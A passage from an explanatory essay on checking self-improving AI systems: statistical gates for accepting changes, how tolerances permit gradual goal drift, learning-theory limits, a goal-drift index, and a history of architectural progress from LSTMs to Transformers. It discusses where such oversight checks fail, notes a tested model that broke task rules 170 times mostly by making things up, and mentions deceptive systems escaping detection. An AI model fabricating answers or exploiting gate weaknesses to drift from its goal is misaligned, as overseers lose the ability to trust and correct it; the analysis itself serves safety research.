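TRUST clearly made the run steadier. The largest fall in test score from an earlier peak averaged 5.0 points under the greedy gate and 0.05 under TRUST. But TRUST's final gain was only 1.2 points higher, which could be chance with so few runs, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. Almost half of the changes the greedy gate accepted brought no improvement, but it also accepted far more of the good ones than TRUST did. PACE again shows that a gate without a budget for the whole run can make few errors over a few dozen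 rounds.

The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes in all its runs, even though Gao and colleagues allowed it a 50% chance of error. It had at most 40 problems on which to show a definite improvement, and so few problems rarely provide enough evidence.

The gains are large partly because Gao and colleagues planted weaknesses in the original harness. On HotpotQA, for instance, its instructions told the model to answer with the first title it saw and ignore everything after it. Removing an instruction like that is much easier than improving a system that already works well. The figures of 45.59% and 2.78% also include changes that left the test score unchanged, so they overstate how often a gate accepted harmful changes.

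### What the tolerance permits

TRUST's results are much better than its formal guarantee, which is that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes will lower the score by ten points or more. A change that lowers it by nine points doesn't count as an error, and each new version becomes the standard for the next. Thirty accepted changes that each lowered the score by one point would lower it by 30 points in total, and the false evolution rate would still be zero. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on updates to medical prediction software, which calls this kind of decline "bio-creep". If the score measured how well a system kept its goal, this decline would be goal drift.

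When Gao and colleagues set the tolerance to zero in their HotpotQA runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gate accepted no changes, partly because ties no longer counted as evidence for the new version. With a tolerance of 15 points, 58% of the accepted changes brought no improvement.

All these guarantees depend on a fixed standard of judgment. In the TRUST experiments, the model's weights, the task source and the scoring formula never changed. The Statistical Gödel Machine can replace the weights, but Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the confirmation data and the record of the budget in a protected layer that no proposed change can alter.

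### How much can a system change and still learn?

A system that keeps changing itself can also lose the ability to learn reliably from the data it has. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a theorem on when this happens. The theorem concerns a learner's hypothesis class, which is the set of all the predictors it could end up with, such as every straight line that might separate two kinds of points on a page. One measure of the class's capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that its predictors can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot divide any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three.

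When a learner chooses from a class of predictors with limited capacity, learning theory guarantees that it can do almost as well as the best predictor in the class. For any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever their source. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of all the classes it could reach, taken together.

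Without such a limit, for any number of training examples, m, the system can reach predictors that label some set of 2m points in every possible way. Suppose coin flips decide the true labels. A learner that has seen at most m of these labels can only guess the rest, so on average it will be wrong on at least a quarter of the points, even though some reachable predictor gets every point right. No value of m is large enough to avoid this. Limiting each class separately is not enough either. A class with a single predictor can't adjust to the labels at all, but an endless series of such classes could together fit any set of labels.

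Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a learner that sorts numbers into two groups according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times, so the capacity of the class is d + 1. The learner may raise the degree by one whenever this appears to help. Raising it often improves the fit to the existing examples and can't worsen it, because the simpler polynomials are still available. By degree nine, the learner can fit any ten examples perfectly, but if coin flips decide the labels, it will still be right only half the time on new examples.

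With ten fixed examples, raising the degree above nine can't improve the fit. To prove that capacity will grow forever, Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the system's utility also rewards capacity for its own sake. They do not show that self-improving systems generally have such a utility. Their main theorem doesn't need this assumption, because it describes what happens if the reachable capacity is unlimited, whatever the reason.

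Their remedy, the Two-Gate rule, accepts a change only if it passes two checks. The new class must lie within a family of predictors whose capacity is at most K, and someone must fix this family before looking at the validation data. The new predictor's error rate on those data must also be lower than the old one's by at least 2e + τ. Here τ is the smallest true improvement worth having, and e is a margin for sampling error that covers every predictor in the family at once. Apart from a constant factor:

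e ≈ √[(K + ln(1/δ))/n]

where n is the number of validation problems and δ is the chance that the margin fails. Even if the old predictor's measured error is too high by e and the new one's too low by e, a measured gain of 2e + τ means a true gain of at least τ.

Because the margin covers the whole family, the system can reuse the same validation problems for any number of changes without adding to the risk. The room for improvement still limits how many changes it can accept. If the first version is wrong 30% of the time, the best predictor in the family is wrong 10% of the time, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

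This protection needs a lot of data. If the constant factor is 1, a margin of one point takes about 130,000 validation problems when K is ten and about ten trillion when K is a billion. A neural network's capacity generally grows with its number of weights, so the rule in this form requires too much data to be practical for large models. Wang and colleagues accept that such models often perform far better on new examples than worst-case theory predicts. A system that crosses their boundary loses a guarantee but won't necessarily fail.

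In this theory, an architecture matters only because of the predictors it makes possible. A system could therefore adopt a completely unfamiliar architecture in one step if that architecture's predictors belong to the approved family. The gate would reject any other architecture, however well it scored. Wang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the gate stays fixed or keeps the same limit whenever it changes.

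### Can a test measure goal drift directly?

The gates described so far measure only performance. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) try to measure changes in the goal itself with a number called the Goal Drift Index. The index compares a system's current answers with its original ones by meaning (as a language model encodes it), vocabulary, format, and the overall distribution of recent answers. The comparison is always with the original system, which is necessary to detect gradual drift.

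They tested the index on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. The model Qwen3-8B revised its answers in response to feedback, for up to 20 cycles per task. The average programming score rose from 0.672 to 0.795, and the mathematics score rose by a similar amount. Truthfulness improved only from 0.678 to 0.704, and the model broke the rules for those tasks 170 times, most often by making something up. The average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas, below the threshold of 0.44 meant to mark serious drift.

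The evidence for that threshold is weak. Sahoo and colleagues set it, along with the weights of the four measures, using human judgments of whether answers in a small calibration set had drifted. The paper gives the size of that set as 18 tasks in one place and six in another. It also gives two figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable result, 27.5% and 91.5%. Sahoo and colleagues did not run a comparison without the safeguards, so the results can't show how much drift the safeguards prevented.

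The larger problem is that the index measures changes in text. When a model corrects a wrong answer, the meaning and perhaps the format change, so the index rises even though the goal may be the same. More worrying, the index can stay low when the goal is wrong. The AI that learned to collect keys behaved just as its designers wanted while keys were scarce, so an index based on its behavior in that setting would have shown nothing wrong. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method also cannot detect a goal that was wrong in the original system, and that it may fail with a very capable or deceptive system.

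### When a redesign makes the old tests uninformative

A statistical gate certifies a system's score on problems from a known source. We need experience with similar systems to infer anything from that score about the rest of the system's behavior. A driving test can be short because examiners know how people who can park and merge tend to drive on other roads. They would learn much less from giving the same test to a machine that had learned to drive in some other way. There is some reason to expect old test results to remain informative after a small step. After a large design change, the new system may earn the same score by a different method that fails in different places, and the gate's error rate doesn't include that risk.

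Old tests can also become too easy. If two versions both answer every problem correctly, they tie every time, and a gate that requires improvement will reject all further changes, however valuable they are elsewhere. A gate with a tolerance may instead approve every tie. With TRUST's ten-point tolerance, a gambler who always stakes half would turn 1 into 100 after 86 ties in a row. Given enough problems, the gate would approve any new version that also scored 100%, whatever else had changed.

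Developers can write new tests for a new design, but Wu and colleagues argue that a certificate issued under the old rules cannot authorise a change to the evaluator, which needs a separate argument for its validity. Giving each redesign a new error budget also gives up the original guarantee. With 20 redesigns and a budget of 5% for each, the combined limit on the chance of error would be 100%, which guarantees nothing. Developers could divide a single budget among all the redesigns, but that would cover only errors due to chance. If the new tests measure the wrong thing, running more of them will not reveal the mistake.

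## How much of past progress in machine learning came from changes of architecture?

A redesign makes old tests less informative, so it matters how often a self-improving system would need one. The history of machine learning is some guide, although human researchers made those changes and judged them almost entirely by performance. A system might get far through minor adjustments if the large gains of the past came from hundreds of them, but if those gains came from a few new architectures, it would have to accept a redesign or give up most of the gains.

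### Measuring a change by the compute it saves

Researchers usually express the value of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations) needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a certain score and a new one needs 250, the gain is 4×. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, the leading image-recognition network of 2012, with 44 times less compute.

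The gain may depend on the target score. If a higher score takes the old method 100,000 units of compute and the new one 5,000, the same change of method now gives a 20× gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that, on a graph of capability against compute, a method with a constant gain shifts the line sideways, while a method whose gain grows with compute makes the line steeper.

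### From LSTMs to Transformers

The main architectural change in language modeling was the move from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to Transformers. An LSTM reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It keeps a fixed-size memory and computes at each token what to erase and what to add. If the thousandth word of a passage depends on the first, information about the first word has to survive 999 updates.

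The Transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps a separate set of numbers for every token instead of a running memory of this kind. In each layer, an operation called attention compares a token with all the earlier ones and takes information directly from those that seem most relevant, so the thousandth word can use the first in a single step. The network can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits modern hardware, whereas an LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next. But the computation attention requires grows with the square of the passage's length.

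Researchers had added attention to LSTMs before 2017, but the Transformer, introduced that year, was still a large change in design because it removed the LSTM's running memory. A checker that had learned to read that memory would find no corresponding part in a Transformer.

### What the smaller changes were worth

Gundlach and colleagues first measured the effects of changes that researchers have made to Transformers since 2017. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The target loss of 5.3 was undemanding, since it corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 0.5%.

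| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU in place of GeLU) | 1.17× |
| Newer way of encoding each token's position | 1.44× |
| Rescaling the activations before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Simpler formula for that rescaling | 1.09× |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05× |
| Newer optimiser (AdamW in place of plain gradient descent) | 1.67× |

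Mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each token, are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues rely on other published experiments and assume a gain of about 2×.

If the gains were independent, they would multiply, and a Transformer with four components returned to their 2017 form would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their results give only 1.33×, though this figure is imprecise, since a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7×. For the full change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplying the gains gives 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Dividing these two figures by the corresponding gains from the later changes (3.55× and 1.33×) leaves about 6× for the original Transformer in both cases, so nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the smaller, later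 changes.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components adapt to one another. A modern car with a Model T engine may run worse than the Model T did, so comparing it with the same car running on its own engine would overstate how much better the modern engine is.

A self-improving system that tested each change against its current version would avoid this error, because gains measured in sequence multiply to exactly the total. But most of the gains it measured would be small. A total of 1.33× spread evenly over four changes is about 7% each, and even 2.7× is only about 28% each. A statistical gate needs more data to confirm smaller gains.

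### The Transformer's advantage grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss that each architecture reached at each level of compute:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute and A is a constant for each architecture. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute increases. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

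The small difference between the LSTM's exponent, 0.067, and the modern Transformer's, 0.093, has a large effect on compute. To bring the loss down from 5.3 to 4.4, the fitted curves require about 27 times as much compute for the Transformer and about 98 times as much for the LSTM. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore grows from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at 4.4. The gain is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or roughly C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the later changes give about the same gain at every scale.

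When Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute that leading developers used in 2023, the move from LSTMs to Transformers gave a gain of 352×, and all the changes they considered gave a combined gain of 3,360×. Since gains multiply, their shares are easiest to compare in doublings. This one change of architecture supplied about 8.5 of the roughly 11.7 doublings, or 72%.

The remaining factor of about 9.5 includes the later components, mixture-of-experts and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended that developers put most of any extra compute into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. The gain from this correction also depends on scale, but it stays below 10× over most of the range that developers use. The correction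 doesn't change the architecture, so a gain can depend on scale without any redesign.

### A redesign whose gain arrives later

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers came years before most of the capability gain. A developer who made the switch at the scale of the smallest experiments would have measured a less than tenfold gain in efficiency. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) points out that an LSTM can be more efficient than a Transformer at still smaller scales. The rest of the Transformer's advantage appears only as developers train larger models, which they can do without changing the design again.

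The usual measure of progress is misleading because it depends on which older model is used as the baseline. Developers of leading models have multiplied their training compute by about 4.2 each year. If the LSTM's compute grows at this rate, the fitted exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage over it grows by about half each year, even if nobody improves the Transformer. The same series of models would show no progress in methods if it were measured against an earlier Transformer with the same exponent.

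*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme case to show what follows if compute stops growing. If T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, the conventional assumption is that capability equals A × T, so better algorithms always help. In the extreme case, capability equals min(A, T) × T. With T at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further does nothing until T also grows. The paper says that Gundlach and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that the conventional assumption is wrong. Their experiments used models too small to justify that word, though the assumption does look doubtful.

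A gate that compares two versions at their present size would undervalue a redesign of this kind and might reject it. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could in principle accept it, but only after proving a claim about models far larger than any it had trained. A statistical gate could test both designs at several sizes and compare how quickly each improves with size, but it would have to trust that those trends continue at larger sizes.

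After the switch, however, most of the gain comes from larger versions of the same architecture. Developers have to compare unlike designs only once, and they can do it early, while the system is still weak. That is better for preserving goals than a redesign that makes the system far more capable in one step. Using larger versions doesn't restore the part-by-part check, though, because developers often train a larger model from scratch, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

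### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The 352× figure is an extrapolation to models larger than any that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Their largest Transformer had 29 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. Epoch AI objected to an earlier version of the study because its LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, while its conclusions extended to 10²³. The gain was 29× at the lower of the two loss levels, so a factor of more than ten in the estimate depends on the curves keeping their shape far beyond the experiments.

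A small error in the exponents would greatly change the result. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's by 25% in each direction. When they held the loss at 10¹⁶ operations to its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but the resulting curves no longer matched the measured losses. In every case, the move from LSTMs to Transformers and the better division of compute together still accounted for most of the total gain.

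The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to train Transformers at different scales and have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Removing dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings at larger sizes might make the LSTM's curve steeper. Training also traced errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have made it harder for the LSTM to learn connections between more distant tokens. But every passage was only 128 tokens long, and Transformers tend to have the greatest advantage on long texts.

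### A much smaller estimate from published models

Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's contribution from published results, without training new models for comparison. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of weights, its amount of training data and its publication date, which stands in for improvements in method. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This amounts to a gain in compute efficiency of about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023.

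Ho and colleagues estimate the gain from the Transformer at 7.2×, with an interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. That is about 2.8 of 14.4 doublings, or 20% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues give this estimate as 60×, apparently because Ho and colleagues also quote a result from Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 design on English–French translation with 61 times less compute.

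Much of the difference between 7.2× and 352× comes from the formula. Ho and colleagues assumed that a Transformer lowers the reducible part of the loss by a fixed percentage, which they estimated at 4.6%, whatever the size of the model. Under this assumption, the gain barely changes with scale, from 6.6× at 10²² operations to 7.2× at 10²⁵. If the Transformer's real advantage grew with model size, the formula had no term for that growth. Because models were getting larger every year, the growth could easily have shown up as an effect of the date instead.

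Ho and colleagues recognised the problem and also tried formulas in which the exponents changed over time, which predicted the data nearly as well. No pair of models in their collection showed a gain close to 22,000×, and they warned that some recent innovations may bring little or no benefit to small models. They added that 7.2× could be too low if the Transformer mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute useful, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest it did.

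They also looked for a year in which progress suddenly became faster. The difference was pronounced when they divided the data at the start of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, but not when they divided it at the start of 2018, 2019 or 2020. They did not consider this strong evidence of a sudden speedup because the data included so few older models. A change in the rate of progress would also be hard to find this way, because its effects build up over several years.

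Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a different objection. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in a given year, but some have better methods than others, and this probably affects how much data and compute they choose to use. If the developers with the best methods can release a leading model with a modest amount of data, while their competitors use more to try to catch up, the formula will underestimate the value of extra data and overestimate the progress that comes with the passage of time. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the formula will make the opposite error.

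Ho and colleagues' formula implies an exponent of about 0.04 for data, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. If this kind of selection caused the whole difference, Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Applying the same correction to weights as well as data would reduce the 22,000× estimate to about 3×. This is less than Gundlach and colleagues measured even for very small models, so the correction is probably too large. Whitfill calls it a first-pass estimate and does not claim to know the direction of the bias. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether developers with better methods used more data or less.

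Controlled experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues avoid this bias because the experimenters choose both the method and the compute. Published models might also show whether gains depend on scale if there were enough of them at widely different sizes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which makes several further estimates of progress from published models, concludes that there are too few. The 72% share rests on a better-supported central assumption than the other result, because the exponents differed wherever Gundlach and colleagues measured them, but its exact size is still very uncertain.

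### Progress from better data

Even with the extrapolation, the total of 3,360× is about 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better training data could account for some of the difference. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later. At its best guess of tenfold progress a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't differ enough to plausibly explain a gain that large. Epoch AI concludes that data and scale must both play a large part. It also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by an architecture whose advantage depends on scale.

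Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the contribution of data directly. Pretraining is the first and usually longest phase of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict a large body of text. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with every combination of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. When training used 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data gave a gain of 12.0× over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave 3.7×. The oldest collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest draws on much more of the web, with a trained classifier selecting the most useful text.

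Patel and Han describe the gains from the recipe and from the data as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, the two gains multiplied together would be about 44×, but the combined gain that Patel and Han report, 1.57× a year, comes to only about 15× over the six years. Measuring the gains separately therefore overstates the total, as it does for the components of a Transformer.

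This is consistent with the 72% share, because the oldest recipe, GPT-2's, already used a Transformer. The experiment therefore begins after the change of architecture that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. Both studies broadly support the view that later changes to the model have saved little compute in small models. Patel and Han warn against concluding that these changes were unimportant, since many of them made very large training runs possible by preventing numerical failures or saving memory. Their models were too small to show that benefit. They also suspect that selecting text carefully matters less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from mediocre data.

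Training data seems well suited to improvement in small steps. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that automated researchers could make this kind of progress by trying different data and measuring the results. The architecture stays the same throughout, but a model trained on different text may learn different things, so keeping the architecture doesn't guarantee that the model's goal will stay the same.

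### Reasoning models and the trend since 2024

The largest recent gain in method, the reasoning model, did not depend on any known change of architecture. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. OpenAI probably built it by training its earlier model GPT-4o further on chains of reasoning, including with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts.

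Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a reasoning model, based on an S-shaped curve fitted to the benchmark scores of earlier GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several mathematics and science tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×. The additional reasoning training probably used less than 20% as much compute as the original training.

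This makes reasoning training a good candidate for a large gain from a modest change, but part of the gain comes from producing more text. In one comparison between Anthropic models, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, and longer thinking made the model produce 10 to 20 times as much text. The gain also varies by task: reasoning models did much better at mathematics but barely better at creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suspects that the method also depends on scale and would have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

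Epoch AI reports in *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. If reasoning training had only reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a fixed factor, the score should have jumped once and then risen at its old rate. In data up to the start of September 2026, Epoch AI finds a linear trend of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year over the same period, but this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of reasoning training, because developers moved much of their effort to reasoning models.

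A straight line over two years can hide small jumps. The first reasoning model in the index, o1-mini, scored 136.6, and the full o1 scored 142.7 about three months later. That is an increase of 6.1 points, compared with 3.7 at a rate of 14 points a year. But o1-mini was a smaller model, and the uncertainty in each score is several points, so the difference is weak evidence of a jump.

The change of slope also appears in a measure from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four measures of progress, and reports that progress on METR's became about 40% faster in October 2024. One plausible explanation is that reasoning training gave developers a new way to keep improving models, by increasing the reinforcement learning and the time a model spent on each problem. The index cannot confirm this, because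 developers were also spending more on everything else. It also cannot rule out a contribution from new architectures, because the companies behind many of the leading models don't publish their designs.

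## Can a new architecture be reached by steps that each help?

If much of past progress came from a few new architectures, a self-improving system would eventually need new architectures too. It could still reach them gradually if a path of small steps leads from the old architecture to the new one, the system can find that path, and every version along it passes the gate. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

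Small checked steps can reach a new architecture only if the versions the gate accepts form a path from the old design to the new one. Some path of small edits nearly always exists, because an engineer can turn any program into any other by deleting and adding one line at a time. But most of the versions in between won't run, and the gate rejects those.

Finding such a path takes few tests if every useful step is on a known list. Suppose ten changes lead to the new design, and each one helps once the one before it is in place. A system that tries every remaining change at each step needs at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 tests, although the changes could come in 3.6 million orders. The search is much harder if someone still has to invent one of the ten.

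### Changes that help only together

Suppose a design scores 50% on a test. Change A alone lowers the score to 45%, change B alone lowers it to 47%, and both together raise it to 60%. A might add a component that writes its results in a new format, and B a component that can read only that format. If the two effects added up, the combined design would score 42%, so their interaction adds 18 percentage points.

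The old design is a local optimum because every available single change makes it worse. A greedy gate that tests one change at a time rejects both A and B, so it never reaches 60% however long it runs. A gate that also tests pairs will find the better design, but it has many more candidates to try. One hundred possible changes form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million groups of four. Testing each candidate change to an architecture usually requires training another network.

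Testing more candidates also raises the risk of false positives. If none of the 4,950 pairs were better than the old design, a gate that tested each at the 5% level could still accept about 250 of them. To keep the chance of any false acceptance below 5%, it would have to test each pair at about the 0.001% level. By Wu and colleagues' formula, confirming a ten-point gain at that level takes about 4,300 problems per pair. Testing 100 single changes with the same overall error limit takes about 3,200 problems each. The stricter level therefore adds only about a third to the number of problems per test, and most of the extra testing comes from the number of pairs.

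The system can also get past the dip if the gate accepts losses of up to three points, since it can then adopt B at 47% and then A at 60%. But the gate would also accept any other change that loses up to three points, and most of those won't lead to a better design. The system could instead keep the weaker version in an archive and continue developing it alongside the current one.

Whether the old design is a local optimum depends on what counts as one change. If a programmer combines A and B into a single edit, there is no intermediate version that performs worse, but the checker then has to compare two versions that differ in both parts.

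Dips like this one often don't show up in published experiments, because researchers usually test a finished design by removing one part at a time (ablation). Removing A from the combined design leaves 47% and removing B leaves 45%, so A appears to add 13 points and B 15. Those figures are correct for the combined design, but adding either part alone to the old design would have made it worse.

### A design that is better only with more compute

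A gate can also reject a good design because it tests the design at too small a scale, as the growing gap between LSTMs and Transformers suggests. Suppose the old design reaches a loss of 10 × C^(−0.05) with C units of training compute, and the new one reaches 20 × C^(−0.07). The new design has a higher loss when C is small, but its loss falls faster as C grows.

| Compute | Loss of old design | Loss of new design |
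|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 3.16 | 3.99 |
| 10¹² | 2.51 | 2.89 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The curves cross where C^0.02 = 2, so C is 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A gate that tests both designs at 10¹² to save money will reject the new one. More test problems would not help, because the new design is worse at that size. In this case the new design is one step away and the system has already found it, so the gate is the only obstacle.

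Between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ units of compute, the old design's loss falls by 21% and the new design's by 28%, so a gate that extended both trends could predict the crossing. But if the new design's exponent were 0.065 instead of 0.07, with the same constant of 20, the curves would cross at about 10²⁰ units, 100,000 times more compute than an exponent of 0.07 would require.

### The Transformer's ancestors

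Researchers reached the Transformer through a series of published systems, most of them for machine translation. BLEU, the usual score for translation systems, measures how closely a system's wording matches human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used one LSTM to read an English sentence and another to write the French translation. The first LSTM had to encode the whole sentence in 8,000 numbers, whatever its length. A single model of this kind had a BLEU score of 26.17, or 30.59 when it read the English words in reverse order, which brought the opening words of the two sentences closer together. A conventional phrase-based system, built from many separately tuned components, scored 33.30. Only a combination of several LSTMs did better, with five together scoring 34.81.

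A gate that compared single systems would therefore have rejected the switch to neural translation. But Sutskever and colleagues also kept the phrase-based system and used an LSTM to help choose among its 1,000 best candidates for each sentence, which raised the score to 35.85 with one LSTM and 36.5 with five. A process that accepted only gains could have added a neural network this way and removed the older parts later.

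The next step, in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), was to replace the fixed-size summary with a separate set of numbers for each word of the source sentence. The network is still recurrent, like an LSTM, but it uses attention to draw on the most relevant source words as it writes each French word. With the same data and training procedure, the score rose from 17.82 to 26.75, with the clearest improvement on long sentences. The new network also read the source sentence in both directions, so attention may not account for all of the 8.9-point gain. But *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported a gain of 5.0 points from one form of attention, so attention clearly helped on its own.

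But this was a gain only over other neural networks. After longer training, Bahdanau and colleagues' network scored 28.45, still well below the phrase-based system's 33.30. It beat that system, by 36.15 to 35.63, only on sentences whose words were all in its vocabulary. Researchers found that promising enough to continue, but a gate based on the overall score would have rejected the network.

In *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) then used attention without recurrence. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The network matched up related words in the two sentences and compared each match separately. It was right 86.3% of the time, matching the best earlier model, an LSTM-based network with about nine times as many weights. Adding attention between the words within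 each sentence, now called self-attention, raised the accuracy to 86.8%. The basic version ignored word order, which often works for this task but not for translation.

Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-wrote that paper, later proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention in the work that became the Transformer. By then, other researchers had already replaced recurrence with convolutions in translation models. Convolutions combine each word with its neighbors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reports a score of 40.46 on English–French translation for the best convolutional system, against 39.92 for Google's recurrent one.

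The smaller of the two Transformers in that paper scored 38.1 on the same task, below both of them, though it used about 42 times less training compute than Google's system. On English–German it beat Google's system by 27.3 to 24.6 with a seventh of the compute. The larger Transformer led on both language pairs. A gate based only on the smaller model's French score would have rejected the design, while one that accounted for compute would probably have kept it.

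### Could recurrence be removed in parts?

Removing recurrence without making other changes would have broken a translation system. A recurrent network gets word order by reading the words in sequence. Self-attention without position information would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same set of words, so Vaswani and colleagues added numbers that mark each token's position. They also ran several attention operations, or heads, side by side, because a single head blurs words together by averaging over many of them. With only one head, the score on their development data fell by 0.9 points. *Why Self-Attention?* (2018) likewise found that a network with only self-attention needs many heads to connect distant words.

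These supporting changes can come first, while the network is still recurrent. Domhan (2018), in *How Much Attention Do You Need?*, turned a recurrent translation network into a Transformer one part at a time, training each version three times. On English–German, the average scores were:

| Design after each change | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Standard recurrent network | 25.5 |
| No input feeding | 24.6 |
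| Rearranged layers and simpler attention | 23.8 |
| Several attention heads | 24.4 |
| Position information | 24.1 |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling of activations) | 24.0 |
| Attention to the source after every decoder layer | 25.5 |
| Additional feed-forward layers | 26.7 |
| Self-attention in place of recurrence | 27.6 |

Input feeding passes the network's latest output back in when it predicts the next word. This improves translation but prevents parallel training, one of the Transformer's main advantages. Removing input feeding was the first change, and a greedy gate, which rejects any change that lowers the score, would have stopped there. The score stays below its starting value through the first five changes, returns to that value at the sixth and exceeds it at the seventh.

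With everything else in place, the final step, replacing recurrence, adds 0.9 points. That step can be split in two, because the encoder, which reads the source, and the decoder, which writes the translation, are separate. Domhan found that self-attention matters much more in the encoder, and that a recurrent decoder did just as well in most settings. A system could therefore replace recurrence first in the encoder, for a better score, and then in the decoder, for faster training. A gate that required a better score would reject the second change.

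So recurrence could be removed in steps, but not every step helped in the order shown. Another order might avoid much of the dip, for example by adding the extra attention and feed-forward layers before removing input feeding.

Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, kept recurrence and added other recent techniques, including multiple attention heads, layer normalisation and better training methods. Their recurrent network scored 28.49 on English–German, compared with 24.67 for the Google system it was based on and 27.94 for the larger Transformer. On English–French it scored 41.00 and the Transformer scored 40.73. It took about as long to train as the Transformer but used twice as many processors.

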